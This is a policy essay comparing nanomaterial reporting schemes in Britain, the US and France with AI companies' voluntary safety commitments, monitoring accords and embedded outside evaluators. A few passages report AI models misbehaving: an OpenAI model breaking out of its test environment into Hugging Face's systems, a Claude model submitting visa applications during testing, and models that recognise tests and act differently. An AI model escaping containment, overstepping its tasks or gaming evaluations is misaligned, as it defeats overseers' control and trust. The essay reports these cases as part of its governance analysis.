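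Public attitudes may have little effect on law. The forum post cites research covering nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent influence on what government did. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about issues that voters consider low priority, and people in their five-country surveys ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Catastrophe framing might still work directly on politicians. The post credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures by using the catastrophe argument, which does worst with voters. This account comes from a sympathiser, and the parliamentarians' public support does not guarantee their votes.

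Researchers could test this by randomly assigning state legislators to a briefing on either catastrophic risk or present harms, then recording who later co-sponsored an AI bill. If 10 per cent did so after one briefing and 15 per cent after the other, each group would need about 680 legislators, by the standard formula, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible because the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, although colleagues talk to one another and the groups would not stay separate for long.

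Legislators can co-sponsor a bill that never passes. An experiment to test whether warnings change laws would have to randomise whole states, and fifty are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers would have to use historical evidence instead, comparing places that a warning reached at different times to see whether their laws diverged afterwards. For nanotechnology, they would need to know what people feared before the alarm of 2002 and 2003, but the first national survey in the United States to ask about this came too late.

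## What voluntary reporting of nanomaterials delivered

The American and British governments both began with voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials, although the Americans who wanted more regulation of nanotechnology did not want it to be voluntary. France made such reporting compulsory in 2013, and the United States added a binding rule in 2017. There is little record of what industry codes changed, but officials counted what firms filed under each of these schemes. The counts allow a rough comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure.

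### Britain's two-year trial

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) opened the British scheme in September 2006 and planned to run it for two years. It asked companies and universities what they knew about the physical and toxic properties of the materials they worked with. Lord Rooker, a Defra minister, said it was "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved", according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

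Early interest looked reasonable. Defra (2009) counted 37 replies to its consultation on the proposed scheme, 15 of them from companies and trade associations. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) thought the scheme could provide useful evidence, but warned that it could not replace research into the risks and wanted the government to fund that research immediately.

By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions, four from industry and two from universities. Bergeson (2007), an American lawyer who followed the scheme, reported in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that Defra believed more were on the way. Three more arrived by the summer, then none for three quarterly reports in a row. A government advisory committee blamed the guidance, so Defra began to revise it and write to firms about the scheme's importance. In May 2008 the total was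 still nine, as Bergeson (2008) reported in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*. By then Defra was paying for a telephone survey of companies and offering to visit any that wanted help with the forms.

The scheme received eleven submissions in total, nine from industry and two from universities, according to CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009). More companies and trade associations had commented on the plan than submitted data. Better guidance and offers of personal help brought in at most two submissions, so confusion about the forms was probably not the main obstacle.

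### The American programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took longer to start its programme and put more effort into it. It held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005, consulted an advisory committee and two panels of experts, and opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke about the programme at more than 30 meetings.

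The programme had two parts. In the basic part, EPA asked firms to send within six months the information they already had on each material's physical and chemical properties, hazards and uses, on who might be exposed, and on how the firm managed the risks. In the in-depth part, firms would pay for new safety tests on representative materials, following a plan agreed with the agency.

EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) covers most of the programme's first year. By 8 December 2008, 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to. The participants included BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric, but none of these large companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth testing. Only four firms had, all of them with carbon nanotubes or a similar carbon particle. However, the chemical industry's trade body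 had expressed interest in a joint research programme.

Most submissions described what a material was, what it was for and how workers handled it. Very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment, which were the subjects the government knew least about.

EPA then tried to estimate how many commercial nanomaterials had gone unreported. Nobody had a complete list of nanomaterials on sale, so the agency combined its submissions with the Nanowerk website's catalogue of materials for sale and the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products. It left out substances that it regarded as legally new, such as carbon nanotubes. It counted a chemical as commercial if suppliers in the Nanowerk catalogue offered at least five forms of it or if it appeared in at least one product in the consumer inventory. The resulting list had 91 chemicals that firms were probably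 making commercially at the nanoscale, and the programme had received reports on 28 of them.

EPA described the unreported share of the chemicals as "nearly two-thirds", though 63 out of 91 is 69 per cent. Participants had reported 13 chemicals only as research materials, and without those the reported share falls to 15 out of 91, or about 16 per cent. A single chemical can also be sold in many sizes and shapes, and when EPA counted each of these separately, it estimated that firms had left about 90 per cent of likely commercial nanomaterials unreported.

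### Two verdicts on the same figures

EPA nevertheless concluded that the programme "can be considered successful". The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund published *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* in 2009, and on the same day Richard Denison, a senior scientist there, said the agency had "squandered precious time". The group emphasised that the submissions covered less than 10 per cent of more than 1,000 materials, that companies had claimed much of the information as confidential, and that EPA could not tell whether participants had reported everything they made or only some of it. The group did not oppose voluntary measures on principle, and had written one with DuPont less than two years earlier.

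The two sides agreed on the numbers but disagreed about the programme's purpose. In 2005 the advisory committee, which included Denison, had proposed judging it by the participation rate, the amount and quality of the information, the adequacy of firms' safety practices and the lessons learned. EPA based its verdict mainly on the lessons. It had learned how to design a reporting form, received data on 12 of the 14 materials the OECD had chosen for international testing, and discovered several companies that should already have filed legally required notices for their nanotubes or buckyballs. These results were useful to an agency preparing to regulate, but EPA itself said it still needed a higher participation rate.

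The estimate of 90 per cent was rough. The Nanowerk catalogue did not separate commercial materials from research samples and included foreign suppliers, while the consumer inventory relied on manufacturers' claims and so missed companies that made none. Some listed products, such as cosmetics, were not covered by the law EPA was applying. Even if the agency had overestimated the market by a factor of three, the programme would have covered less than a third of it.

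### Why firms held back

Firms did not have to explain why they stayed out, so the evidence about their motives is indirect. Cost was one likely reason. Companies later told consultants studying the French scheme for the European Commission that measuring and describing their materials took most of the effort, a particular burden for small firms (Camboni, Bowman and colleagues, 2014, *Study to Assess the Impact of Possible Legislation to Increase Transparency*). Toxicity studies cost far more than measurements, and a firm that shared one risked helping its rivals, because EPA put the non-confidential submissions on its website, where competitors that had reported nothing could read them for free.

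Firms also wanted to protect trade secrets, and two of the American participants claimed their names as confidential. But EPA and Defra both promised confidentiality, and most firms still did not report, so concern about trade secrets cannot be the whole explanation.

Fear of regulation fits the American evidence better. EPA reviewed every submission much as it would review a new chemical, and it pursued participants that had missed a legal filing. A company lawyer who read the invitation could reasonably have advised against volunteering. By January 2009, however, EPA had found no submission that called for action against an unreasonable risk. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the firms with the most worrying materials may have stayed away.

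Companies also told Camboni and colleagues that some business partners had begun asking for "no nano" products to avoid the paperwork. A voluntary scheme makes this problem worse, because only the firms that report get the "nano" label.

### France's compulsory register

Starting in 2013, France required anyone who made, imported or distributed more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare it. In the first round, 933 declarants submitted 3,409 declarations according to Food Packaging Forum, or 3,941 according to Camboni and colleagues. After officials removed mistaken entries, 2,776 declarations remained. They covered about 279,000 tonnes of nanomaterials produced in France in 2012 and 143,000 tonnes imported.

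France's 3,409 mandatory declarations and the 123 materials reported voluntarily in the United States count different things, so the 28-to-one ratio between them overstates how much more mandatory reporting delivered. In France a manufacturer and each of its distributors could file separate declarations for the same substance, and most declarations came from importers and distributors. EPA counted each material once per participant, but treated different sizes of the same chemical as separate materials. Comparing the number of chemicals is fairer. The French declarations covered between 243 and 422 substances and the American submissions covered 58 chemicals, so France received reports on roughly four to seven times as many.

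The French rules also covered many familiar products. Around 80 per cent of the declared substances had been on the market in some form before 1981, and companies complained of having to declare pigments and dyes that they considered safe after decades of sale. The American programme had a narrower legal scope, but it accepted materials that existed only in laboratories, which inflated its total. Some of these differences raised the French total and others the American one, and nobody has worked out their combined effect. Still, France has a much smaller economy than the United States, and differences in definition alone seem unlikely to explain why it had 933 declarants against 29.

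Mandatory reporting also covered substances that were exempt from registration under the European Union's main chemicals law. Camboni and colleagues estimated that firms made or imported between 50 and 60 per cent of the declared substances in quantities too small to require registration. Even so, consumer and environmental groups complained that carbon nanotubes and nanosilver, two of the materials that worried them most, were absent from the results.

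### What the French declarations contained

ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, examined the register's quality in *Nanomaterials* (2020). Firms had filed 52,000 reports between 2013 and 2017, an average of about 10,400 a year, three times the number in the first round. But 90 per cent of the data describing the materials, such as particle size, surface area and electric charge, were unusable, and only 10 per cent of reports gave correct information about what the material was for. Toxicologists need these details first, to judge how a particle might behave and who might be exposed to it.

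ANSES blamed the concessions the authorities made when the register opened. To help firms get used to reporting, the authorities had allowed exemptions and flexible answers, which firms were still using years later. The agency wanted to end the exemptions and suggested checking the entries, which implies that the scheme had not included systematic checking. Strict confidentiality rules in the regulations also limited what ANSES could publish about the identity of substances, and some public health bodies had no access to the data.

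The American volunteers seem to have described their materials better than the French firms, which were required to report. Most of the American submissions included properties and uses, although EPA had not yet assessed how complete these were. The difference is not surprising, because a firm that volunteers usually thinks it has something presentable to show, while a firm required to report may do only the minimum. France therefore had a fairly good list of who handled nanomaterials and in what quantities, but a poor account of the materials themselves.

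The register did have uses. In 2014 the French authorities were planning to use it to study the health of workers exposed to seven nanomaterials, and Camboni and colleagues thought that insurers might use its data to price the risks of production. In 2020 ANSES reported that health bodies were using the data to estimate people's exposure. But firms had to declare their materials without having to test them, so researchers could use the register to decide where to look for harm, but not to establish whether there was any.

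### The American rule of 2017

In its January 2009 report, EPA wrote that it would consider using its legal powers to compel reporting and testing. It had held these powers throughout under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American chemicals law. It proposed a reporting rule in April 2015 and issued the final version, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, in January 2017. The rule took effect that August after a three-month postponement, more than twelve years after the first public meeting.

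Critics had warned that a voluntary programme would delay binding rules. Denison said the advisory committee had told EPA in 2005 to start preparing compulsory measures immediately, alongside the voluntary ones. If it had, the binding rule might have arrived several years earlier. But the voluntary programme can explain only the first few years of delay, because EPA knew by January 2009 that most firms would not report and then took another eight years to finish the rule.

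Part of the difficulty was a legal argument that had come up in the ETC Group's 2003 complaints. Several commenters told EPA that it could not ask separately about a nanoscale form because the Act covered chemical substances, not particle sizes. EPA replied that the Act let it demand any information it might reasonably require, and that small particles might affect health differently.

The rule requires a company to report once on each nanoscale form it makes or processes, including its identity, the quantity, the uses, the likely exposure and any existing safety data. A company planning a new form must normally report 135 days before starting production. The exemptions are broad:

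- companies with annual sales below $11 million
- small quantities made only for research
- materials that a company has notified to EPA as new chemicals since 2005
- information that a company already gave to the voluntary programme
- substances whose small size gives them no special property that is a reason for making them that way

EPA did not require any testing and said it would not publish an inventory of the materials. Environmental Defense Fund (2017) objected to several of the gaps in the rule, including the exemption for past notifications, which would miss anything a company had learned about its material since filing. The group still welcomed the rule because the agency could "at last begin to get basic risk-relevant information".

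The rule produced very little information. EPA had first planned for 1,043 responses a year. EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020) put the estimate at 285 a year, after the deadline for reporting materials already on the market had passed. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal of an Existing ICR Collection* (2024) reported 27 submissions in three years, about 3 per cent of what the 2020 estimate implied, and lowered the forecast to nine respondents a year. Bergeson and Hutton's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (2026) gives a total of 90 from the start of the rule to May 2025, with a single notification in the latest year.

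| Scheme | Legal force | Period | What firms filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Voluntary Reporting Scheme | None | September 2006 to September 2008 | 11 submissions |
| US, Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program | None | January to December 2008 | 123 materials (58 chemicals) from 29 companies or associations |
| France, compulsory register | Binding | First round, 2013 | 3,409 declarations (243 to 422 substances) from 933 declarants |
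| US, reporting rule | Binding | August 2017 to May 2025 | 90 notifications |

The voluntary American programme collected reports on more materials in under a year than the binding rule collected notifications in almost eight. EPA attributes the low total partly to the exemptions, which is plausible because the firms most willing to report had already done so in 2008, and makers of legally new materials had a separate duty to notify the agency. Companies could also decide for themselves whether their particles had a special property that mattered, and some may have ignored the rule. The figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because EPA still had no complete list of the companies that should have reported. It could learn a lot by asking a hundred suppliers from a commercial catalogue why they had not filed.

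### Permission before production

EPA got better results from an older requirement. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA and wait for a review before making or importing a new chemical. Bergeson and Hutton report that since January 2005 the agency has received almost 300 such notices for nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes, buckyballs and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). It has allowed many of these materials only under conditions, such as protective equipment for workers, a ban on releases to rivers and lakes, and limits on the uses a company may sell them for.

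A company that neglects this notice risks its right to sell the product, which is much more than it risks by neglecting a one-off information form, especially when nobody knows it should have filed. The notice also comes before production, when the company still needs the agency's approval. EPA can require tests as a condition of that approval, so it can get data even from firms "not inclined to voluntarily test", as most were in 2008.

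This route is weak because of how EPA defines "new". In January 2008 EPA confirmed its long-standing position that two forms of a substance with the same molecular identity are one chemical. Carbon nanotubes count as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite. Ordinary titanium dioxide ground into nanoparticles does not count as new, so its maker needs no permission. The 2017 rule was supposed to cover such materials, but it has produced fewer reports than any other part of the American system.

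Both parts remain in place. EPA's web page *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, last updated in August 2025, lists the reporting rule alongside the review of new chemicals. In July 2026 EPA issued another case-by-case rule, for one type of carbon nanotube, according to Nanotechnology Now's *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*.

### European chemicals law

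The European Union chose to adapt its general chemicals law, REACH. The 2006 law makes companies register substances they produce or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year. By January 2009 the European Commission had decided that REACH already covered nanomaterials and was considering whether they needed rules of their own. Specific information requirements for substances in nanoparticle form did not apply until 2020.

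ANSES does not think these requirements make the French register redundant. The European threshold is ten thousand times the French one, so a company can sell several hundred kilograms of a potent nanomaterial without registering it under REACH. Companies also register jointly, which makes it harder to trace who supplied what. But REACH requires safety data that the French form does not, and an agency can check the files. In 2025 the European Chemicals Agency was checking those for titanium dioxide nanoparticles and separately evaluating zinc oxide, according to OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026).

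European legislators have still not agreed on what a nanomaterial is. The Commission recommended a common definition in 2011 and revised it in 2022, but the laws on food, cosmetics and chemicals developed separately and do not all use it. The European Parliament did not approve a change to the definition in food law. The Commission was considering using the common definition in its revision of the cosmetics law. In mid-2025 it planned to propose a revision of REACH that December, partly to fix problems with the 2020 requirements.

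The disagreement affects reporting because a company has to decide whether its powder qualifies before it can declare it. Changing the required share of small particles can bring an old pigment under the rules or exempt it. In France, a substance counts only if at least half its particles are between 1 and 100 nanometres. ANSES wanted to lower that threshold because materials with a smaller share might still be harmful. Many companies in Camboni and colleagues' study wanted a narrower scope that would exempt products with a long record of sale.

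## How AI companies' voluntary commitments have held up

AI companies made their first safety promises to the American government in July 2023. Officials running the nanomaterial schemes could at least count the forms that firms sent in, but these promises came with no form and no official to collect one. The seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

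### The 2023 White House commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, with independent experts doing part of the testing before release. They agreed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who found flaws, and guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They also agreed to label AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. Nobody was responsible for checking whether they did these things, and a company that broke a commitment faced no penalty.

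In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance two years later. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text, then looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 on each indicator for each of the sixteen companies. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

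The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23, and Apple came last with four. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, for which the study gives two averages, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds, so the average cannot exceed 20.8 per cent and the lower figure must be right.

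The companies did best on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but many earned the points only because they made no models that produce them. A sunscreen firm could have done well on the Foresight Institute's score sheet for the same reason. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which they presumably wanted to do anyway to help sales. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

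A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its commitment. The companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security arrangements private. High scores are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have tested its models without promising to. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies building the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose business already fitted the promises. Comparing them with similar companies that did not sign, such as Elon Musk's xAI, would better show whether signing changed anything.

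### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The next set of promises was more precise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would test for that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

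By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, although xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. Anyone can check whether a company has published one, but it is harder to know whether the company will follow it when doing so becomes expensive.

Some evidence suggests that the frameworks affected companies' conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters against help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in the company's policy. This resembles DuPont's decision to hold back its iron particles, in that each company applied its own rule to a particular product and accepted some burden.

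But companies also loosened their rules. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that nobody would be safer if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. Google kept its framework but was slow to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, an accusation it disputed.

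Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable, since a company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of pausing and may achieve very little. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic received praise for the pledge. The companies at least changed their rules in public, so outsiders could compare the old and new versions.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders can question. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, had already reviewed a pilot report in 2025, seeing internal documents and interviewing key employees. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let it read five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

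### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had proposed the idea and circulated the draft, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had been among the six best scorers on the 2023 commitments, well ahead of Nvidia, so poor safety practice does not seem to explain their absence.

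*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

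The text had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce its plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board is softer, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date.

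These dates are an improvement on 2023, but they mostly concern appointments. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no set date by which the auditors must finish. The reports go to the company's own board, and each company writes its own minimum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators by December, so the deadline matters more for the other four.

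The Accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and considers this a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from a stricter rule, but she is right that the title of auditor means little without a standard behind it. A company could meet the deadline by hiring either a firm that checks whether paperwork exists or one that tries to make the model misbehave.

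Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord has no penalties and created no new legal duty, though its signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The government can still put pressure on a company without a written penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the task force took its first action after a Claude model in testing submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that wants federal contracts would probably take this seriously. But such a warning depends on who is in office and how they feel about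 the company, and companies cannot know beforehand what would count as a breach.

Other governments tried something similar in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Call, while Microsoft signed the Call but not the Accord, so companies can choose the promise that suits them.

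### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have gone furthest beyond what anyone required of them in outside testing. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed the outside testers of its model o3 as the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, and the published results showed o3 to be better aligned than a Claude model, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported. No nanomaterial firm published results favorable to a rival in 2008.

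These testers usually saw a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A model may do serious damage before then, while the company is using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems long before anyone would have sent the final version to outside testers. Apollo sells this sort of work, but the example supports its argument.

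In early 2026, METR tried a broader method in which several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers then approved which private facts METR could publish, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to giving outside evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, to verify that it kept its promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs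 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

On 5 November METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its power to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

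Readers therefore have to trust METR about the evidence, but no longer have to trust Anthropic alone. Brinsa (2026) shows why this matters in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate but left a misleading impression, which only someone with access to the private figures could have pointed out.

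In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued a month before the arrangement began that METR could not do the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that some of those companies' employees also use. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss them.

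The point about authority is the stronger of the two. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less likely to depend on any company's fees. The funding does not weaken friendships, but METR's complaint about the "factor of 2" suggests that its staff will contradict Anthropic in print. Even full independence would not help them if Anthropic withdrew their access.

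OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and described rules for access, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo is allowed to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

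Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The programme plausibly does fulfil the Accord, so a weak promise shared by six companies can give one of them an acceptable excuse for not keeping a stronger promise it made alone. OpenAI may still widen access after the pilot.

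Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after investigating how they had handled sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety and feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

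The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, but an evaluator needs staff who will tell it things the company would prefer to keep quiet. Whoever decides what staff may tell an evaluator therefore controls much of what the evaluator learns. OpenAI's November rules include a section on discussions with employees, which at least puts the question in a written agreement instead of leaving it to managers' judgement.

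### What the law now requires

Some of these promises are now backed by binding rules that apply when a company ignores its voluntary commitment. California and New York passed laws in 2025 aimed at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act covers similar models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
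|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
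| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; secure the models; report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main contribution of California's law is that the state's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its published framework, whereas companies that broke the Seoul commitments risked only embarrassment. But companies still write their own frameworks, and can weaken them at any time if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law would not have forced Anthropic to keep a pledge to pause, only to explain why it was dropping the pledge.

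The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to investigate it. This protection does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so an employee who goes to one would have to rely on the company's own rules. California also does not require an independent audit. The Accord goes further than the law on this point, but nobody can enforce it.

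European law makes more substantive demands. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce the risks, whether or not they have promised to do so. An accompanying code of practice, which most large American developers have signed, generally also calls for them to use independent outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, which matter far more than a million-dollar fine to a company with tens of billions in revenue.

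The American federal government has no equivalent. Under a June 2026 order, developers can give national security agencies up to 30 days of access to their most cyber-capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the agencies cannot block a launch.

### The case for private governance

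A strong reason to let private bodies do much of this work is that governments are slow. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers adjust their models almost weekly. Legislators had based several legal thresholds on the amount of computation used in training. These thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly among the most advanced but gained much of their ability from a different kind of training. California's law uses such a threshold and could have the same problem.

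The nanotechnology record supports Amodei's point about speed. The American rule on reporting nanomaterials took more than twelve years. Amodei made his pledge in September 2026, METR had staff inside Anthropic by the middle of October, and it published an assessment three weeks later. A government agency would probably not have hired its staff by then.

Ball's argument from expertise is also partly right. Developers know their own systems best, and they employ many of the people who can evaluate those systems. But governments can hire experts too, and the American and British institutes helped test o3.

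Antitrust law is a third consideration, and the one outsiders most easily overlook. Ball notes that competitors risk breaking it if they share safety research directly, so they need a government or private body as an intermediary. The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and agreeing on a testing method is probably safe enough. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, because it would restrict what competitors sell. Anthropic, for example, has concluded that pausing alone is pointless, but it cannot easily promise to pause with its rivals. A law that bound all of them would solve both problems.

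Ball proposes that the government authorise several private overseers, which would compete for developers' custom, rather than leave companies to police themselves. A developer that met an overseer's standard would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. Overseers might lower their standards to win clients, so he adds safeguards against this. Companies would risk losing their legal protection, much as biologists working with recombinant DNA once risked losing federal grants. The Accord offers no comparable reward, and no public body licenses its auditors.

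### Compared with the nanomaterials record

AI companies have taken part more fully than nanomaterial firms, most of which ignored the British and American schemes. The six signatories of the Accord include the makers of the strongest American models. This is partly because a handful of companies can reach agreement more easily than several hundred powder manufacturers. AI companies are also better known. A small maker of nanoparticles could stay out unnoticed, but when Microsoft and Amazon stayed out, reporters named them within two days. However, the best open models now come from Chinese companies, none of which signed the Accord.

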